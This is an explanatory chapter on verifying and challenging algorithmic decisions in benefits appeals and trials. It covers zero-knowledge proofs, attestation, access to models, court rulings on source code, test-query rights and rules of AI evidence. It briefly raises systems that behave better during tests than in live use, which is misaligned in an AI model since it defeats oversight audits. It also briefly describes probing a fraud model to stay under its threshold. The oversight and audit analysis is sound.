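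It is already practical to prove what a small model computed while keeping the model secret. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues published a method that does this for decision trees and can also prove how accurate a secret tree is on a known set of cases. For a tree with 1,029 nodes and 5,000 test cases, generating the accuracy proof took 250 seconds and checking it took about 16. A supplier that calls its scoring model a trade secret could use a method like this to prove that version 4.2 gave the claimant a score of 0.73, and to prove how many test cases that version got right.

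Proofs for large language models are much harder to produce. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. But the tests used texts of 2,048 tokens, and ten pages of the claimant's file would exceed 6,000. zkGPT, from 2025, needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for a model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than two days. The real figure could be lower, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Two days might be acceptable for a single appeal, but not for every file.

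These systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because the equations require it. The supplier therefore has to use this rounded version in its daily work too, or the proof will cover what a slightly different model would have written.

TOPLOC, a method the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, takes less computation but gives up some of the secrecy. It stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output. Someone with a copy of the model can later process the same text and compare the resulting activations with the fingerprint. The comparison allows for small rounding differences, so it works even when an exact replay would fail. In the developers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms. An escrow agent with a frozen copy of the model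 could run this check for the tribunal.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors support attestation, which lets an expert check which program and model they ran. The processor loads the program and the model into a protected area of memory, calculates their hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The expert checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved model. Attestation is far faster than a cryptographic proof and works with large models. In a 2024 test by the company Phala and others, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

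Attestation could also make a log more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that relays an agent's requests in protected memory, so an outsider can check that nobody has switched off the recorder. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen key would defeat it.

Stolen keys are a realistic concern. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. With these keys they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including a machine that used Nvidia's processors. The attack requires physical access to the computer, but the party with an interest in falsifying the record may own it. A tribunal should therefore give attestation more weight if an independent data centre runs the machine.

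Proofs and attestation identify the model that ran, but they do not show whether it is faulty. Vela and Pellicer found such a fault in their own hash-checked system, which was supposed to distinguish several types of attack from normal network traffic. Because of a defect, the certification process had always trained the model to give only two answers. The benchmark datasets did not expose the defect, but when Vela and Pellicer tested the certified model on a recording of real traffic, it classified all the legitimate traffic as malicious. After they corrected the defect, the model recognised about 87% of that traffic as normal.

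## Giving the affected person and the opposing party access

Vela and Pellicer found the defect in their certified system by running it on new data. The claimant's expert could look for faults in the authority's models the same way, but only if the authority or a court grants access. Access can range from a copy of the claimant's own record to a full copy of the model. The table ranks the main forms, starting with the one that would let the claimant show the most about a trained model like the one that scored her.

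| Access | What she could show | What she still could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, with the program that runs them | Anything that repeated tests can reveal, without the authority watching or limiting them | How an opaque model reaches its outputs |
| Test access, the right to run her own inputs through the model | Whether a particular input changed her result | How often the model is wrong |
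| Validation files, with the individual test results | How often the model is wrong about people like her | Whether it was wrong about her |
| Comparable cases | Whether the authority treated similar claimants differently | Why it did so |
| Her own data and score | Whether the authority used the right figures | Whether a wrong figure changed the result |
| Source code without the parameters | Mistakes in how the software prepares her data and applies the threshold | What the model learned from past claims |

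She should still ask for her own data first. The authority can provide it easily, and a wrong income figure in it may be enough to win the appeal.

### What source code reveals

Source code comes last in the table because a trained model's output depends mainly on its parameters. The same code could give the claimant 0.73 with one set of parameters and 0.20 with another. Her expert could still use the code to find ordinary programming mistakes in the software around the model, such as counting a late report twice or comparing a monthly income with an annual one.

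In conventional software, programmers write the rules themselves, so the code shows how the program decides. Spain's BOSCO program, for example, checks whether people who apply for a discount on their electricity bills are entitled to it. In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the Spanish foundation Civio describes how it won access to the program's workings. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest ordinary court, weighed the competing interests and decided that the government had to hand over the source code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. Because Civio relied on the transparency act, it did not need to have lost a benefit itself. If the program had been a neural network, Civio would have learned much less from the code alone.

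### Two courts on the same DNA program

Courts in New Jersey and New York disagreed about access to the code of TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program for DNA mixtures. In New Jersey, prosecutors used it to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in 2017. His lawyers asked for the code to challenge the program's reliability before trial. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

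A defendant in New Jersey must first show a "particularized need" for such code. The trial judge considers how specific the request is, whether it has a rational basis, including support from an expert, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett's expert submitted a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why.

The judges were influenced by faults in other programs. When outsiders examined the code of FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions, they found that it silently dropped some of the DNA data from its calculations. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, this made it overestimate the likelihood of guilt. FST may have started dropping data after a validation study, in which case the study could not have caught the fault. The judges also noted that TrueAllele's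 developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of its seven peer-reviewed validation studies and advised on the other. None of the seven checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

The evidence for reading code is weaker for STRmix, a rival program. The judges cited errors in its code too, but conceded that testers had found them first. The program's developer, STRmix (2021), complained that several briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about the program. Reading code is most useful where testing can't show whether a program's output is correct. A tester can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with.

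A year later, the New York Court of Appeals came to the opposite conclusion in *People v Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield's lawyers wanted to see TrueAllele's code so they could challenge DNA evidence in a murder case. The majority thought about 25 validation studies, the approval of state regulators and the method's use elsewhere were enough to show that scientists accepted it. Wakefield also argued that the code was in effect a witness against him. The majority replied that nobody can cross-examine source code, and that his lawyers had been able to question Perlin.

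The way the lawyers made their requests may have affected the two results. Wakefield's lawyers submitted an expert's affidavit but called no expert at the reliability hearing. They requested the code under a rule about documents in the prosecution's possession, but the prosecution did not have it. When the prosecution refused, they did not ask the judge to find a particularized need. Judge Jenny Rivera thought it wrong to accept the program without independent review of its code, but she upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. New York Appellate Digest (2022) notes that a future defendant might still obtain the code under a protective order. The claimant's lawyer should therefore have an expert explain in writing what she could test with each requested item.

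### Secret scores for teachers

A court can also question whether the authority may use the score at all, without ordering disclosure of the trade secret. Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results. The vendor, SAS, treated its code as a trade secret. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the district never audited the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them.

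In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that a score might be wrong for many reasons, "ranging from data-entry mistakes to glitches in the computer code itself". He thought the proper remedy for such a policy was to overturn it and leave the trade secrets intact. The parties then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said this effectively ended the use of the scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

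If the supplier refuses all access, the claimant can ask the tribunal to disregard the score. The authority would then have to prove the overpayment with other evidence, which could suit her better than an order to disclose.

### Face recognition in New Jersey

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division went further than the DNA ruling. Police had identified Francisco Arteaga as the suspect in an armed robbery after software matched his mugshot to grainy security footage. He said he had never been to New Jersey. The judges ordered the prosecution to give him 13 items, including the software's name, version and source code. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that the decision did not become the turning point reformers had hoped for.

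Other defendants then copied the list, including Tybear Miles, whom police had found by running an Instagram photograph through face recognition during a murder investigation. The trial judge granted him the same 13 items, and the prosecution appealed. In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected the automatic use of the list in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). The prosecution must disclose which face recognition tools it used and how it used them. The judges expect a fair trial to require at least this much in most cases. Miles may get the source code later if he can show that he needs it, but he acknowledged that he did not yet know whether he did.

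The prosecution had already handed over two searches, each with ten possible matches. In one, images of Miles took the first five places, but in the other he came eighth. Without any source code, his lawyers can ask why the police pursued him and not the seven ranked above him. The prosecution argued that face recognition had only been a lead and would not be evidence at trial. The judges still ordered disclosure, partly because the material might help Miles challenge the later identifications or point to another suspect. The benefits authority could similarly argue that the score only selected the claimant's file. She could cite this ruling in reply as persuasive precedent, although it binds only courts in New Jersey.

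### A study of 168 cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), the widest survey of such disputes, covers 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. The challenges concerned jobs, housing, health care, policing, benefits, credit and online platforms. The survey defines full access as obtaining the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases, and partial access as obtaining outputs or being able to infer patterns from aggregate data. It defines a win as a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

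| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with access won 101 of 109, and those without it won one of 11. The one win without access was a case about California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry. All six losses with full access involved online platforms, and Stewart attributes them to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

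Explanations made no visible difference. Challengers with access won 92% to 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost.

These figures do not show that access helps challengers win, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn away clients whose cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and defendants often settle when the documents are damaging. In borderline cases, challengers were also counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so well-prepared cases were more likely to be put in that group.

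Stewart also classified every case alone. Stewart reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access for 47, but that does not show whether another researcher would agree. The number of cases lost without access is 10 in the main results, 12 in another table and 13 in the list of cases. The list records Wakefield's case as a win with full access, although the court refused him the code and upheld his conviction. Three of the cases lost without access were brought by drivers against Uber or Lyft and failed because of arbitration clauses, so better evidence might not have changed the outcome.

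If every pending case with access failed and every one without access succeeded, the success rates would be 72% with access and 64% without. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on 11 resolved cases. The study is decent evidence that people rarely win without seeing any evidence, but it can't show how much test access would improve the claimant's chances.

### A right to query the model

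Stewart proposes a right for people to test a system before anyone files a lawsuit. The claimant would choose which changes to test, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the authority chooses the change she is told about. She would have 30 days after the decision to request access to a test version. It would return a score, a confidence interval and her percentile among applicants, but nothing about the model's internals.

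Each person would get 50 queries. A standard set of 10 to 15 would check for sensitivity to characteristics such as race, sex and age, and the rest would be for her own suspicions. Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

- a change that should be irrelevant reverses the outcome;
- it moves her by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves her by more than five points when she is within ten of the threshold;
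- at least three changes together fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference, but it does not automatically lose. Stewart offers the numerical limits, which rest partly on informal testing, as starting points for regulators.

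The organisation would have to run the version that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour, which would give organisations a strong reason to store old models. An organisation might also program its system to behave better during tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks and punish any difference between test and live processing.

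The claimant can't rely on this right yet, because it is only a proposal. She would have to ask the tribunal to order similar tests under its ordinary powers over evidence.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

Owners' most common objection is that access would expose their trade secrets. In the EU, a court or supervisory authority weighs that interest case by case. American courts usually issue a protective order, but its terms can make access useless. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through them. His company nevertheless offered Pickett's expert only a supervised, video-recorded inspection, at which the expert could take only handwritten notes and could not run the code. The expert would have been automatically liable for $1,000,000 for any breach.

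The defence proposed a separate computer with the necessary software, screenshots of relevant lines of code, a ban on experts who work for competitors, and court sanctions for leaks. The New Jersey Appellate Division found these terms reasonable and left the details to the trial judge. It pointed out that the model order of a federal court in California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, contains no automatic financial penalty and allows experts to print portions of code.

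A court can also appoint a neutral expert. New Jersey's highest court did something similar in 2008 when it ordered the maker of the Alcotest breathalyser to submit its code for independent review, which revealed significant errors. This protects the secret well, but the expert may not look for the fault the claimant suspects, so the court should let both sides give the expert questions and test cases.

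### Gaming, other people's data and cost

An authority that looks for fraud will also worry that dishonest claimants could use queries to learn how to avoid detection. Stewart replies that 50 queries explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs. This is less reassuring for the claimant's model, which has only three inputs. If the score rises with the income mismatch, someone could repeatedly halve the range to find the largest mismatch that stays below the threshold. With 101 possible amounts between zero and €5,000, this takes at most seven queries.

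Stewart would allow only indirect access to fraud detection systems, for example through licensed representatives and after a delay. This seems sensible here, since a representative could run the tests and report only the results that bear on the appeal. The risk is also limited because claimants can't edit the tax office's records. If they respond by sending in their reports on time, that should benefit the authority. An authority that gives counterfactual explanations also already tells people roughly where the threshold lies.

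Comparable cases and validation files contain other people's data. The authority can remove names and round the amounts, and a protective order can restrict the files to the expert. Handing over a model may also disclose data. A tabular foundation model works only if it has access to the authority's past claims, so a working copy would include them. The expert should test such a model on the authority's computers.

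The cost depends heavily on the form of access. Stewart estimates it from comparable procedures, which cost $5 to $10 for a dispute about a credit report and €15 to €50 for a request under the GDPR. If all 420 people who lost their payments in the earlier fraud example each asked for a €50 test, the authority would pay €21,000. Reading all of TrueAllele's code at Perlin's pace would take 17,000 hours, or $3.4 million at $200 an hour. A sensible expert would not read every line, but the difference in cost is a good reason to order tests first and code only if the tests reveal something odd.

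### A test plan for the claimant

The claimant disputes all three inputs in her record. She says that the wages behind the €650 mismatch belong to another woman, that she was in hospital when one of the three late reports was due, and that her one change of address is not a reason to stop a benefit. Each objection suggests a change to test.

Her expert should write the plan down and give it to the tribunal before running anything. For the scoring model, 28 queries are enough:

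| Queries | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The logged figures, at the start and again at the end | 2 | Check that the model is the right version and stays the same |
| No mismatch, two late reports and no change of address, singly and in every combination | 7 | Find out which of the disputed points could have changed the result |
| Mismatches from €100 to €1,000 in steps of €100 | 10 | Look for sudden jumps |
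| Zero, one, four, five and six late reports | 5 | Look for scores that move the wrong way |
| Two to five changes of address | 4 | Measure how heavily the model penalises moving |

With a limit of 50 queries, she would have 22 left to follow up on anything strange. The scoring model always returns the same score for the same inputs, so she needs to run each query only once.

Suppose the score is 0.31 without the income mismatch, 0.68 with two late reports and 0.57 without the change of address. Each score is below the threshold of 0.70, so any one of these changes would have kept her file from going to the language model. If she proves that the wages are not hers, she can show that the authority's mistake put her under suspicion. The change of address helps her only if the tribunal agrees that moving house is an improper ground. If the score had stayed at 0.72 without the mismatch, the wage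 error would not explain why the scoring model flagged her, but it could still undermine the recommendation, which cited the wages.

The language model needs a different test because its answers vary. It received only pages 1 to 10 of her file, and page 12 may be the letter from the hospital. Her expert should run the original prompt 100 times, then 100 times with pages 11 to 14 added, and 100 times with four irrelevant pages instead, to control for length. The 300 runs would use about 2.5 million input tokens and cost roughly $13, at an assumed price of $5 per million.

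Suppose that, out of 100 runs each, the model recommends stopping payment in 90 with the original prompt, 88 with the irrelevant pages added and 55 with the missing pages added. The missing pages lower the rate by 33 percentage points compared with the irrelevant ones (95% confidence interval about 21 to 45). This would support an argument that the authority left out evidence that mattered. A fall from 88 to 82 could easily be chance. A limit of 50 queries would allow only about 17 runs of each version, too few to detect anything but a large effect. For language models, a limit should therefore apply to the number of versions of the file, not the number of runs.

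## Getting a model's output admitted or excluded as evidence

The claimant's expert now has the results of 28 queries and 300 reruns, and the authority has its score of 0.73. Both sides can probably use this material in a benefits appeal, because the rules of evidence are relaxed there. A British benefits tribunal may admit evidence that a civil court would exclude. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the US Supreme Court let an agency refuse disability benefits based on doctors' written reports, although these were hearsay. The parties in such hearings argue mainly about how much weight the evidence deserves.

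The rules are stricter if the authority also accuses the claimant of a crime. Suppose an American federal prosecutor charges her with fraud and wants to show the jury her score.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers expert witnesses. The party that calls an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
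- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The words "more likely than not" entered the rule in 2023, because many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury.

Judges decide whether a method is reliable using factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, whether it has passed peer review, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method does not have to satisfy every factor. New York and some other states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance alone.

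*Daubert* also requires the method to fit the question. In the Court's example, an astronomer can use the phases of the moon to show that a night was dark, but not that someone was likely to behave irrationally because the moon was full.

The prosecutor has the same difficulty with the claimant's score. A validation study might show that the model is good at choosing which claims to investigate. But in the earlier fraud detection example, only 27% of flagged claims were fraudulent, so a judge could accept the model for sorting files and still exclude its flag as proof of fraud. The score may also fail for reasons specific to the claimant. If the wages attributed to her belong to another woman, the score is not based on sufficient facts, however good the model is.

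### Output without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies if a statistician testifies about the score. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the prosecutor calls a clerk who says only that he entered three figures and the computer returned 0.73, because the clerk offers no expert opinion for the judge to examine. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help the claimant either, since it covers statements made by people.

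Authentication under Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. For a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) accepts evidence "showing that it produces an accurate result". A judge who thinks a method has a 40% chance of being reliable must exclude it under Rule 702, but she could admit it under Rule 901 if a reasonable jury might disagree with her.

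In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, reviews recent cases. One is *United States v. Gafford* (2025), in which a woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, into an envelope addressed to herself. The AirTag led to Gafford's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court found this sufficient under Rule 901(b)(9).

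The AirTag was probably right, but one successful test is very little evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, it rules out only error rates above 95%. Capra warns that the same low standard could lead courts to admit the output of machine-learning systems.

Another federal court was stricter in *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking case. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted phone service. The defence argued that someone had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. The prosecution had only a certificate describing in general terms where the files came from, and the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of their accuracy. Capra likes the result but thinks the judge may have stretched the authentication rule to deal with a question of reliability.

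The law professor Edward Imwinkelried blames the wording of Rule 901(b)(9) for this confusion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses his argument and Capra's reply that abolishing the provision could make it harder to authenticate the output of simple machines.

### England and Germany

English judges can exclude expert evidence that lacks a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, but they more often admit it and leave its weight to the jury. In *R v Atkins* (2009), the Court of Appeal let a facial mapping expert say how strongly he thought photographs supported an identification, although he had no database from which to calculate a probability. Two years later the Law Commission proposed a statutory reliability test for criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, and the courts instead put many of the Commission's proposed factors into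 a practice direction. These include the quality of the data and whether the expert has properly explained the margin of error.

German judges decide by what the law calls free evaluation of the evidence. They usually appoint the expert themselves and must give reasons for relying on the expert's opinion. They can refuse to hear evidence that is completely unsuitable, and in 1998 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a common type of lie detector test met that description. Judges normally accept readings from approved speed cameras without an explanation of how the device works, unless there are specific signs of an error. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that drivers may in principle see measurement data that are not in the court's file to look for such signs.

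The claimant would therefore find it easier to exclude the score in an American criminal trial than in an English or German one. An English or German judge might give the score little weight, which could help her as much as exclusion would if the judge understands the error rates. Exclusion matters more with a jury, which does not have to give reasons.

### Proposed Rule 707

The American committee tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. The draft published in August 2025 would have applied the four conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a witness testifying to the same thing would have had to meet them. It would have exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Department of Justice opposed the draft because it believed that Rule 702 already covered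 AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem.

The draft drew more than 70 comments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association thought courts needed a rule now because parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the College endorsed the rule because such output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

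Critics raised different objections to the draft rule. Some thought it premature. A writer for Above the Law complained that "machine-generated" could include a calculator or a spreadsheet, and that nobody could tell which instruments counted as simple. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) shares the rule's aims but predicts that its text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. That could happen if lawyers treated the rule as an official way to avoid calling an expert.

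Others wanted Rule 707 to contain its own standards for machines. Capra replies that courts would then judge the same tool by different standards depending on whether an expert testified about it.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it instead. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published the new draft in its report that month. It makes four main changes:

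- It covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.
- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.
- The judge may rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.
- The other side must receive reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

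The new definition excludes calculators because they do not predict anything. It might still cover a computer that adds up a short points table, although anyone can check that table by hand. Requiring an expert is a good answer to the Washington Legal Foundation's objection. But the expert might testify only before the judge, and the jury would then see the output without hearing anyone cross-examined about it. The committee's note on the draft therefore suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

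The note also lists what a judge would usually consider. Several items concern steps the benefits authority should have taken long before trial: choosing representative training data, validating the model in circumstances like those of the case, keeping records that allow an audit, and letting independent evaluators use the system. The draft has no legal force, but the claimant's lawyer could use the list to argue that the score fails Rule 702.

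Even if the project continues, no version could take effect for more than three years from May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee invited technical experts and lawyers to discuss the draft at its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the judiciary's work on AI rules as stuck amid protests from lawyers and judges. The committee's parent body, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

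The same committee has prepared a separate rule on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. A party who alleges that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely authentic than not. There is little demand for the rule so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports a survey of 931 judges in which only 15 had faced such a challenge, though some fakes may have gone unnoticed.

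### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in a forthcoming article (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He thinks existing rules work well when an expert relies on AI, but none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would normally be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Some of these statements would still be admissible under the hearsay rule's many exceptions.

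Under this proposal, the hearsay rule would prevent the clerk from simply telling the jury that, according to the authority's language model, the claimant hid her income. Judges and lawyers apply that rule every day, and they would not need a hearing on the model's reliability each time somebody mentioned a chatbot.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules objects to relying on hearsay law for model output because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a model. Bellin could answer that the inability to cross-examine a model is a good reason to exclude its output unless a hearsay exception applies.

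The hearsay exceptions may cause more trouble. Several of them assume that people are likely to tell the truth in certain situations, such as when they admit something that could harm them. This assumption makes no sense for a scoring model. The exception for routine business records might admit the scores that the authority produces every day. An opponent can defeat that exception by showing that the record is untrustworthy, but then the judge has to examine the model's reliability, and the claimant has the burden of proof.

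### Courts that rejected AI output

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man accused of killing three people wanted to show a Washington jury a bystander's phone video that his expert had enhanced with AI. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and the software had generated the extra ones. As Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains, the judge found that the video showed the model's estimate of what should be there instead of what had happened. He excluded it as unreliable and potentially misleading. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes his concern about "a time-consuming trial within a trial" over the model's methods.

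The defendant had offered the video, so strict rules on AI evidence can hurt the people they seem meant to protect. The claimant's own expert would also have to satisfy those rules.

*Matter of Weber* (2024), published by the New York State Unified Court System, concerned a family trust that had kept a property in the Bahamas. An expert estimated how much the trust had lost by not selling the property earlier, and used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations. He could not remember his prompt, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot a similar investment question on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should undergo a *Frye* hearing.

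The judge had already rejected the expert's testimony for other reasons, such as using the wrong period. The three answers also differ by only about 0.3%, which might not matter in a rough cross-check. The stronger objection is that the expert had not kept his query, so nobody could repeat it. The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the response was to check them with experts. That response is weak evidence, because a language model's answers about itself may not reflect how it works.

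In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman thinks the court did not need a special rule for AI. An expert who uses a spreadsheet already has to disclose it so that the other side can check the assumptions, and the same duty covers a prompt. This seems right for expert witnesses, but it does not solve the problem of the clerk, who gives no expert opinion and so has no method to disclose.

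In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), which Capra's memo also covers, a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert's estimate of patent damages. He had used two commercial tools to measure the importance of patents, but could not explain how the first calculated its scores. He understood how the second worked, but he had given all its factors, including the number of inventors named on a patent, equal weight without a reason. An expert can therefore explain how a tool works and still fail to show that its output measures what he says it does.

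Other experts have got into trouble by using a language model to help write their reports. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a misinformation expert's declaration because it cited articles that GPT-4o had made up. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in 2026 in which an expert's use of ChatGPT for his report worked against him. These cases offer little guidance on whether a well-tested model's output is admissible, since the problem was that the experts had not done their work properly.

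Judges can also object to AI material where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona, the sister of a man killed in a road rage incident showed a video of his AI-generated likeness addressing the court. According to gen-ai.news' *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), an appeals court later found the video had carried "undue emotional weight".

### Rules in the states and in Canada

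American states have not agreed on a solution either. Some place duties on the people who offer evidence. A 2025 Louisiana statute requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. In Connecticut, lawyers and people who represent themselves must independently verify any evidence that generative AI produced. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that they could lose their case if they don't.

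A verification duty works when the output states facts that someone can look up. A lawyer can check a chatbot's summary of the claimant's file against the file itself. It is much less clear how a lawyer would verify a score of 0.73, since running the model again would show only that it gives the same answer.

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and planned to release the text in November, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. The Canadian Judicial Council, by contrast, has issued non-binding guidance that applies existing principles, such as reliability and the right to cross-examine. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports that the Council wants judges to decide claims of fabrication on the evidence in the case, not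 on speculation. An Ontario court took this approach in *R. v. Medow* (2025), when it rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

### Whether the court needs an explanation

None of the *Daubert* factors requires anyone to explain how a method reaches its results, so a judge could admit an opaque model's output because it is almost always right. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules writes in its note on the revised Rule 707 that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not proved it reliable. An expert can overcome this presumption by describing how developers trained the model and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

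Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose 2025 article Capra's memo quotes, say that an explanation for a court must reasonably represent what the system did, be understandable to the listener, and contain enough detail to justify the output. They doubt that any expert can fully do this for generative AI. Courts could accept a more general account of how the system works, or accept good test results in place of an explanation. Another article in the memo proposes that AI evidence should be "explainable enough", with an audit trail of the tools and a procedure that others can reproduce as far as technically possible. This standard is practical, but it is about keeping records, and a model that is wrong half the time could still meet it.

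Whether test results can replace an explanation depends mainly on whether testers can find out the right answers. In face recognition they can, because they know who is in the test photographs. Testers could also have checked the software in *Puloka* by blurring a sharp video, enhancing it, and comparing the result with the original. The video's defenders had no such study for forensic use. They might have had a much better argument with such a study, even if the software stayed opaque.

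The patent tools in *NuVasive* were different, because a patent's importance has no true value to compare a score with. The expert could defend the score only by explaining why the factors behind it measured importance. A likelihood ratio for DNA has a similar problem, although testers can at least check whether the software distinguishes people who contributed DNA to a sample from people who didn't. In such cases, an explanation may be the best evidence of reliability available.

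A party also needs an explanation when the reasons are in dispute, for example when the claimant objects that the authority penalised her for moving house. The method she uses to prove that the change of address affected the score must be reliable too.

Another argument for requiring explanations is that someone who understands how a model works might notice that it failed in the disputed case, which an average error rate cannot show. This is an advantage of interpretable models, but it is a weak reason to demand a post-hoc explanation of an opaque one, because that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its result and could persuade a jury to trust a wrong one. For opaque models, it would be better to require validation on cases that closely resemble the disputed one and access for the other side's expert.

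### The methods under the Daubert factors

The table shows how the factors apply to the main methods an expert could use in the claimant's case. "No known ruling" means no published decision is known to have accepted the method for this purpose.

| Method | What it can prove | Testing and known error rate | Standards, peer review and acceptance | Accepted by a court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How the score divides among the inputs, compared with a stated group | No general error rate; SHAP was close to random guessing in most tests of whether raising an input raises the output | Many peer-reviewed papers; no agreed settings or reference group | No known ruling |
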